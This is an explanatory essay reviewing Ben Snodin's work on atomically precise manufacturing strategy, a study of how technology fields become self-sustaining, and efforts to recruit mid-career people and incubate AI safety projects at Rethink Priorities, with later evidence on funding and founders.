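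In November 2022, Snodin and his Rethink Priorities colleague Marie Davidsen Buhl released a database of more than 40 articles, sorted by usefulness to newcomers. They repeated the call for two or three people.

Snodin was not one of them for long. In May 2022 he expected to spend about a quarter of his time on nanotechnology strategy over the next year, but thought there was perhaps an even chance that he would do very little. EA Pathfinder took up most of his time until September. *The Rethink Priorities Existential Security Team's Strategy* (Snodin, 2023) then set out a plan for his team to spend 65% of its time helping people start new projects, 25% on broad strategic questions and 10% on whatever came up. By May 2025, when his three-year target fell due, he had moved into AI safety. It is unclear whether anyone else filled the places.

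Snodin said that people who expected transformative AI (TAI) soon, and thought AI safety work at least moderately tractable, could reasonably put nanotechnology aside. Many more people expect TAI soon now than in 2022, so by his reasoning the case for working on nanotechnology before TAI has weakened.

In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) reviewed the subject and complained that older, speculative papers still dominated discussion of its risks and benefits. Snodin had made a similar complaint two years earlier.

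People monitoring nanotechnology now have more technical work to follow. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) describes work with a scanning tunnelling microscope, the kind of instrument used on the "hard path". The Canadian government and Canadian Bank Note, whose project Snodin had named in 2022, funded it. McCluskey had written that progress would stay too slow to need much attention as long as the research was confined to a few labs with a couple of researchers each. This team is far larger, with more than 40 contributors.

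In September 2026, AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* reported that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States had developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. Snodin had said the slow build-up might not happen if the hard path proved surprisingly easy or if AI short of TAI helped. Neither result is close to a factory that makes useful products, but both are the kind of news he wanted someone to follow. Both teams also worked openly, as he had expected.

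### How technology fields take hold

Anyone watching for early signs needs to know roughly what a field looks like shortly before it takes off. Snodin and Megan Kinniment published a study of this question in 2021. They wanted to know when a field becomes self-sustaining, meaning it can attract money and expertise without relying on a particular small group of people or funders.

They chose ten academic fields that each aimed to develop a technology. For every year, usually from 1920 to 2020, they recorded yes or no for 29 factors, such as whether a prototype existed or a prestigious person was promoting the idea. They worked mostly from Wikipedia and web searches and usually spent 10–20 hours on a field. They also chose two years for each field: an origin year, when somebody first deliberately explored the technology, and an establishment year, when the field became self-sustaining.

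They judged that eight fields had succeeded. Snodin and Kinniment, in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, gave their reasons for each date:

| Field | Established | Main reason for choosing that year |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1955 | Several countries admitted to having reactor programmes |
| AI | 1956 | A workshop at Dartmouth College united the researchers |
| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | Researchers developed the first fully solid lithium batteries |
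| Quantum computing | 1996 | The US government announced its interest |
| Genetic circuits | 2000 | Two papers demonstrated the first human-designed circuits |
| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | A US funding initiative began and several groups were active |
| RNA vaccines | 2005 | Researchers found how to avoid extreme inflammation |
| Clean meat, grown from cells | 2013 | A public event unveiled a prototype burger |

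The eight fields took 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years from origin to establishment, with a median of 18. The two that had not succeeded were APM and Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, an anti-ageing research programme. One had been going for 31 years and the other for 40.

In the 20 years before a field was established, funders who accepted a high risk of failure tended to provide at least $1 million a year in 1990 dollars, and researchers tended to form networks, draw up practical designs and build early prototypes. Often somebody also published a key paper, people came to see the technology as possible and important, and someone with power or money wanted it to happen. In five of the eight fields, a relevant advance in fabrication came roughly 10–25 years before the field was established.

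Technology fields turned out not to need prestigious advocates, international competition or public awareness of the technology to take hold. They also didn't need an idea that easily captured people's imaginations, or governments that saw the field as especially important. Snodin warned that these things might still help a lot, and that many fields might lack them only because they are harder to achieve.

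Risk-tolerant funding was not enough by itself. Some fields had it for more than ten years before they took hold, and both unsuccessful fields had received it for a decade or more. In 2020 the unsuccessful fields looked much like the successful ones had in their establishment years, except that they had no early prototypes and faced opposition from mainstream scientists.

The study counted a device as an early prototype if people had built it to advance the technology and it did at least part of what the finished technology would do. The Canadian-funded work of 2026 arguably meets that standard, which would leave scientific opposition as the one clear difference between APM and the fields that succeeded. That gives anyone who doesn't want APM to speed up a reason to pay attention, though two unsuccessful fields are very little to generalise from.

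### What the numbers can predict

The simplest predictor of whether a field was self-sustaining was the number of factors present. Using logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve, Snodin found that fields with fewer than about 13 factors were very unlikely to be self-sustaining, while those with 19 or more very probably were. Predicting when a field would become established was harder. As a rough guide, he suggested that a field with fewer than 13 factors is unlikely to become established the following year, and that one with more than 20 has a good chance. The chance is lower if the field has had a high count for many years without becoming established.

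He then tested which factors predicted establishment up to 20 years ahead, using a version of the method that discards factors that add little. Early prototypes, strong published results and a belief that the technology would have a large impact stood out in the year of establishment. Prototypes were still a useful predictor about ten years ahead. Snodin called this very weak evidence because, with 29 factors and only eight cases of establishment, some factors will fit well by luck.

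He also estimated the average time to establishment with the two unsuccessful fields counted as not yet established, instead of left out, which raised it to 31 years. Clean meat contributes about 19 of those years, because it is the only field that took longer than the unsuccessful ones have lasted so far, and the method in effect assumes that they will take as long as it did. A commenter suspected that clean meat looked slow only because Snodin had counted from when someone first proposed the idea. Snodin replied that a Dutch researcher, Willem van Eelen, had begun working on it in the 1950s, but the average still depends heavily on the starting date chosen for this one field.

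The most serious weakness is that the same person recorded a field's factors and chose its establishment year. Snodin did this for DNA nanotechnology and APM, and Kinniment for the other eight fields. Someone who sees several factors appear in the same year may be more likely to choose it as the establishment year. To look for this bias, Snodin shifted the factor count and establishment relative to each other by various numbers of years and checked how well they matched. The match jumped sharply when the shift was zero. Sudden breakthroughs could explain that, but he found it suspicious and avoided results that depended on the exact year.

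His general curve kept its shape when he dropped three fields at random, resampled the fields or moved the establishment dates by a few years, so no single date produced the result. These checks can't show whether a researcher was quicker to record a "yes" for a field they already thought was thriving.

In the table, solid-state batteries, genetic circuits and clean meat have establishment years chosen because somebody demonstrated a working example, so prototypes and strong results were likely to look important in those years whatever their real effect. Snodin also reported that the first prototype appeared between origin and establishment in all eight successful fields, which he calculated was very unlikely by chance. But a device built to advance a technology can hardly exist before anyone has deliberately explored that technology, so the definitions rule out one way the pattern could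 have failed, which is a prototype appearing before the field's origin.

Risk-tolerant funding, available researchers and a network of people in contact are three other factors that a self-sustaining field has almost by definition. The opposition from scientists is also hard to interpret, since it tended to appear as fields became more prominent. It may have held APM back, or it may partly reflect the attention APM had attracted.

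The ten fields were not a random sample. Snodin and Kinniment favoured large, well-documented fields, and they probably knew of the two unsuccessful ones through effective altruism and futurist circles, where very ambitious ideas are common. They also wrote up an eleventh field, reusable spaceflight, but left it out. Fields that nearly took hold and then disappeared were hard to find, though they would best show whether the same factors also come before failure.

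One commenter raised a different problem, that a field can be self-sustaining and still do harm. Companies might spend heavily on research to bias it and avoid regulation. The field would then count as self-sustaining but do less good than a small one that depended on a few well-meaning funders. The comment doesn't count against Snodin and Kinniment's results, because they were measuring whether a field can last. But it matters to anyone who uses those results to build a field, because founders have less say over a field's purpose once many funders support it.

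## Recruiting people and starting projects for AI safety

In 2022 Snodin moved from studying how fields grow to trying to help build the field of AI safety. He first encouraged experienced people to change careers, then led a team that tried to launch new projects.

### An appeal to people in mid-career

In *Mid-career people* (April 2022), Snodin urged people aged roughly 27 to 50 to consider leaving their jobs for longtermist work. He addressed the post to his 2018 self, who worked in finance and followed effective altruism from a distance. He thought technical AI safety, pandemic protection and research into which causes matter most all had far more valuable work than people to do it. In his view, there were plenty of ideas, but few people had time to develop them. He thought experienced recruits would be especially useful because managers were short of time and people with professional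 skills need less supervision.

Much of the post dealt with mistaken beliefs that had kept Snodin away. The Future of Humanity Institute's scholars programme offered him a place, though he had thought he lacked the credentials. When he joined, he thought there was a 50% chance that the work wouldn't suit him and he would go back to finance. He found that most areas had so few committed people that a newcomer could become one of the main ones just by staying for a while. He had assumed that the important areas were full of experts, and that any area he spent two years preparing for would have moved on by the time he was ready.

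These are the recollections of someone who got the job, and unsuccessful applicants might remember things differently. Snodin admitted that he tends to see the positive side, but he also listed some drawbacks. The first step might be a six-month grant instead of a permanent job. Salaries of about $60,000–150,000 would mean a pay cut for many people in finance or consulting. Finding the right role could take a lot of exploring, and applicants should expect many rejections.

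A colleague at Rethink Priorities complained that Snodin had never defined "EA work". The colleague guessed that he meant any job with a very large altruistic impact, including jobs in government, but thought at least a quarter of readers would wrongly take him to mean only jobs at effective altruist organisations. Snodin then added a note near the top explaining that he did mainly mean jobs at those organisations, though he also wanted people to consider high-impact work elsewhere. The criticism therefore applies to his advice as well as his wording. An experienced civil servant might do more about AI risk by staying in government than by joining a small charity, and Snodin allowed for this only briefly.

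Another reader thought the jobs sounded too good to be true, because many people want to do research that improves the world, and if the pay was decent and the skills were flexible, there should already be a crowd of applicants. Commenters replied that few people hold the unusual views that make this work seem worthwhile, and that the research is often confusing and slow to reward effort. Snodin agreed about the unusual views but conceded that there weren't many great jobs to step into and that the existing ones often had far too many applicants. There can still be a shortage of people if employers need experience that few applicants have, but that shortage is much narrower than the one the post suggested.

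Snodin also assumed that money was plentiful. One commenter asked what would happen if the Future Fund, the grant-making arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ran out of money and a new recruit had to go back to a bank or technology company. Someone answered that it would be like leaving any failed start-up. FTX and the Future Fund both collapsed that November. The answer still works for someone returning to a bank, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to stay in the field, because losing a major funder also hurts the other organisations that might have hired them.

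### EA Pathfinder and its successor

Snodin and Claire Boine founded EA Pathfinder to give mid-career people this kind of advice in person, and he co-led it from April to September 2022. It later became Successif. When it introduced itself on the EA Forum, Successif (2023) offered mentoring, workshops and peer support, and reported 102 former advisees. When they applied, 44 were interested in global health and 38 in AI safety, and some chose more than one area. In October 2023 Successif began reserving one-to-one advice mainly for people moving into AI safety and governance.

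Successif's advisers had held more than 400 sessions with over 200 professionals by July 2025, according to its post *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising*. A school principal received an offer to manage research at an AI governance think-tank, and a digital designer became a project director at an AI alignment organisation. Another advisee talked to about 100 people before finding a suitable role. These examples support Snodin's view that skills from other careers can transfer, but the post doesn't give the number of advisees who found jobs, or estimate how many would have found them anyway. Readers had asked in 2023 for data on outcomes. High Impact Professionals, a similar service, estimates that it supported more than 50 career changes in 2025.

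Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to Successif totalling $778,570, and its *Successif career advising 2024* (2024) reports a further $1,149,000 over two years.

There is broader evidence that programmes can change careers. Asya Bergal, who works on capacity building at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asked for the four most important influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team funded. University groups came first, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20%. But the survey left out people who went through the same programmes and then did something else, so it can't show how often the programmes work. The popularity of university groups also suggests that the survey is better evidence about recruiting students than about persuading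 mid-career professionals to leave fields such as banking.

### Looking for work that had reduced the risk

In February 2023 Snodin asked on the EA Forum for the best examples of work done or inspired by longtermist effective altruists that had concretely and legibly reduced existential risk. He imagined trying to convince a sceptical friend that such work could succeed. He excluded work done without longtermist motives, and indirect achievements such as getting more people to think about existential risk.

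One respondent acknowledged that examples were hard to find in AI safety, because the danger comes from systems more powerful than any that existed, but suggested research into how AI models work internally and the safety teams at major AI companies. Another pointed to a think-tank report that had influenced the UK government, whose national AI strategy included a section on the risk from very advanced AI. Others suggested a United Nations report that proposed ways to represent future generations, and research on feeding people after a nuclear winter with foods such as seaweed and protein made from natural gas. A survey and a poll had indicated that the food research reduced existential risk, but both measured people's opinions.

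One commenter thought it would be as easy to argue that longtermists had increased the risk, because their money and talent had helped DeepMind and OpenAI grow. Others found that much less clear, since someone less worried about safety might have started similar companies a few years later.

Snodin replied that he found it hard to tell whether the AI suggestions had reduced existential risk. He thought this might be because he didn't understand well enough how AI could cause a catastrophe, but he also had the impression that some knowledgeable people expected little from technical safety work at that point.

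One reader saw the lack of clear successes as a reason to favour causes with measurable results, such as global health. Another answered that longtermism was young, and that nobody can measure a fall in the frequency of something that can happen only once. That explains the lack of proof, but it also means that people working on the wrong thing may never find out. They can still check intermediate steps, such as whether a government adopted a policy or whether a factory could make emergency food at a reasonable cost.

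This was a practical problem for Snodin, whose team was about to start choosing projects by how much they might reduce existential risk.

### The plan for 2023

The team spent much of 2022 looking for "megaprojects", which could absorb very large amounts of money and staff, but gave up that focus after FTX collapsed. Under the strategy that Snodin wrote for Rethink Priorities (2023), which covered April to October, the team was to spend most of its time helping founders start projects of any size. Smaller shares were for opportunities that came up and for strategy research on questions such as what kind of movement effective altruism should be. The team aimed to write five detailed project proposals by the end of June, launch one project and finish one piece of strategy research by the end of October, and publish 11 outputs by the end of the year.

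Snodin planned to try three ways of matching people with projects. The team could choose an idea and look for a founder, or find an exceptional founder and choose an idea to suit them. It could also hire one or two "founders in residence" for 3–12 months and let them develop their own ideas. A salary would make leaving a job less risky, but this approach would cost more and might attract people better at research than at running things.

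On 12 June, about a month after publishing the strategy, Snodin announced that the team would drop the strategy research and the flexible time and work only on AI projects that year. Most of the promising ideas were about AI, work on AI risk suddenly seemed more tractable, and a narrower focus would let the team's four people build expertise and contacts.

The process had three stages: choosing a project, finding and vetting founders, and supporting them as they started. To compare ideas, the team used a weighted factor model, in which researchers score each idea on several criteria, multiply each score by a weight for that criterion's importance, and add up the results. Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation* lists the criteria as potential impact, cost, downside risk, neglectedness and ease of running a pilot.

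About 80% of the roughly 300 ideas came from outside the team. Three researchers spent around two minutes scoring each idea and asked one or two trusted experts in each field about the best ones. One researcher then spent about half an hour on each of the top 30, and a colleague checked the reasoning. The whole process took about 100 hours. In June Rethink Priorities published 20 of the ideas, including better security at AI companies and programmes to help AI researchers move into safety. The team expected to drop about 40% of these after another 5–10 hours' work on each.

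Scores based on two minutes' thought mostly record first impressions, and a weighted sum doesn't make those impressions better informed. The method is a reasonable way to discard weak ideas quickly, but it can easily miss a good idea whose value is obvious only to a specialist. Snodin later decided it hadn't been the best choice. He thought the team should have concentrated on understanding the views of leading people in AI risk, or learned one area deeply before looking for projects in it. At least once, an investigation had suggested a large gap in an area that the team later found surprisingly crowded.

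### From 300 ideas to one founding team

The team seriously considered 19 of the 300 ideas, searched for founders for four and found a founding team for one. Two people were due to start in January 2024 on a project to help US university students worried about extreme AI risks move into policy careers. The original deadline was the end of October, but it had moved to the end of November by the time the team asked for money to hire a temporary researcher, in Manifund's *The Rethink Priorities Existential Security Team research fellow hire* (2023).

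Between April and December, incubation took about 2.5 FTE-years, where one FTE-year is a full-time person's work for a year. The main cost was salaries, and the project also received a starting pot of about $65,000. From these results Snodin estimated that five full-time people with similar skills would launch roughly two projects a year:

1 project ÷ 2.5 FTE-years × 5 FTE = 2 projects a year

The team had also begun running an AI advocacy project itself, which took another 0.4 FTE-years. Counting the project as a second launch would raise the estimate to about 3.4 a year.

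A rate based on one launch is extremely uncertain. If launches happen at random at a steady average rate, the 95% confidence interval for a team of five runs from about one launch every 20 years to 11 a year. The 2.5 FTE-years also leave out the months of planning before April and the founders' own work. A team repeating the process might be faster, since it would already have a list of ideas and some practice. Most importantly, the estimate counts all launches equally, whether the project closes after six months or changes government policy.

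### Why he moved away from incubation

Snodin considered the team's pace only a small-to-moderate reason to doubt its ability to do this kind of work. He gave more weight to funders, who had set a higher bar, taken longer to decide and been more sceptical of incubation than he expected. Tight funding also makes a new project less valuable to the field, because the project competes with existing ones for the same grants. In the strategy, he had imagined a future where good plans and talented founders were so plentiful that only funding held projects back. By December, funding was limiting projects, but good plans and talented founders were also scarce.

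The move to AI had made incubation harder, though Snodin still thought the move was right. Many AI projects have no product to sell and give founders little quick feedback, so ordinary business experience is less useful. Founders need expert knowledge and contacts, and must care a great deal about the risks because a badly run project could do harm. He had hoped to recruit experienced entrepreneurs who were new to effective altruism, but they were a poor match for this work. Many of the ideas needed only an existing team willing to take them on, not a new organisation.

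He also found fewer strong founders than he had expected, but he had little confidence in this conclusion because the team had run only one full search. The terms may have put people off. Rethink Priorities advertised pay of $4,500–6,500 a month before tax during the pilot and wanted familiarity with US policy and AI governance. Someone with that background could probably earn more in a secure job, so there may be far more good founders than would accept those terms.

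Snodin thought an ideal incubator would have staff who had already started several successful projects, expert knowledge of the area and reliable access to money. He advised people thinking of starting an incubator to found something else first. He also suggested approaches the team hadn't tried, such as training a group of potential co-founders together, courting a few very promising people, or designing a project around a particular founder. Several capable founders already working on existential risk had asked for help unprompted, and he wondered whether the team should have done more for them.

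One commenter thought new projects would do better inside larger existing organisations, such as think-tanks, which already have staff, money, contacts and a reputation. This would solve several of the problems Snodin described, although a host may avoid projects that are risky or outside its usual work. Snodin's team already planned to consider running projects in-house. Rethink Priorities later reported that its special projects programme supported more than 50 staff working on AI, and that former members of the Existential Security Team were working under a new name. This partly supports the commenter's view, though helping a group that already has a leader is easier than finding a leader for a new one.

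The policy-career project was similar to a published idea from Rethink Priorities, which had suggested policy competitions, retreats and introductions to mentors, starting with a cheap pilot. Manifund's *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US* names the founders as Coby Joseph and Aishwarya Saxena, who planned to spend 4–6 months from January 2024 developing the pilot, with backup funding from Rethink Priorities. It is unclear what happened to the project after that, so the team's one external launch provides almost no evidence about whether incubation helped.

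### Funding and founders since 2023

In December 2023 Snodin predicted that funding for AI existential risk projects would improve significantly in roughly one to two years. By late 2025 the largest funder in the field was short of good applications. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists unfilled gaps, including better reporting of AI incidents and technology for verifying international AI treaties. Bergal's capacity-building team alone gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* forecast about $1 billion of AI grants that year from its main funding partner. Snodin's prediction was right, and the improvement seems to have been larger than he suggested.

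Money could still be slow to reach projects. A commenter on the May post named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. A Coefficient Giving employee replied that some groups want a wider mix of funders and others are waiting because too few people are available to assess them. Some kinds of work also remained short of money. Dickens, whom Rethink Priorities commissioned to look for neglected AI projects, concluded that policy advocacy received much less money than research. According to an estimate in the summary of his review, putting safety ideas into practice received less than 10% as much funding as research.

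Later evidence supports his worry about a shortage of founders. Coefficient Giving now identifies a missing project, seeks out a founder and pays for the launch. Snodin's team did something similar, but didn't already have the money. Coefficient Giving's staff say this approach has worked very well but takes far more of their time than assessing applications. Founders remained scarce even when a wealthy funder was looking for them, so the poor terms in 2023 can't have been the only cause of the shortage.

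The field grew from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. Competition for entry-level places has grown too. Applications for a fellowship at LawAI, a research institute, rose from 638 in 2024 to 6,089 in 2025, while the institute's staff grew from 20 to 28. Yet according to 80,000 Hours, the field has few experienced managers, and a policy institute whose fellowship drew thousands of applications heard from only a few qualified people when it advertised for someone to help run it. Snodin's 2022 case for recruiting experienced people therefore still applies to managers and founders, but it would mislead most people hoping for a research post.

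Newer programmes use some of the approaches he didn't get to try. The Generator Residency gives people three months to launch their own idea, much like his plan for founders in residence. Some new founders also have the background he recommended. According to MATS's *Benjamin Chang, Eli Rose*, the two were setting up an AI strategy organisation to launch in autumn 2026. Chang has a doctorate in security studies and worked on science policy at the White House, and Rose used to direct AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving.
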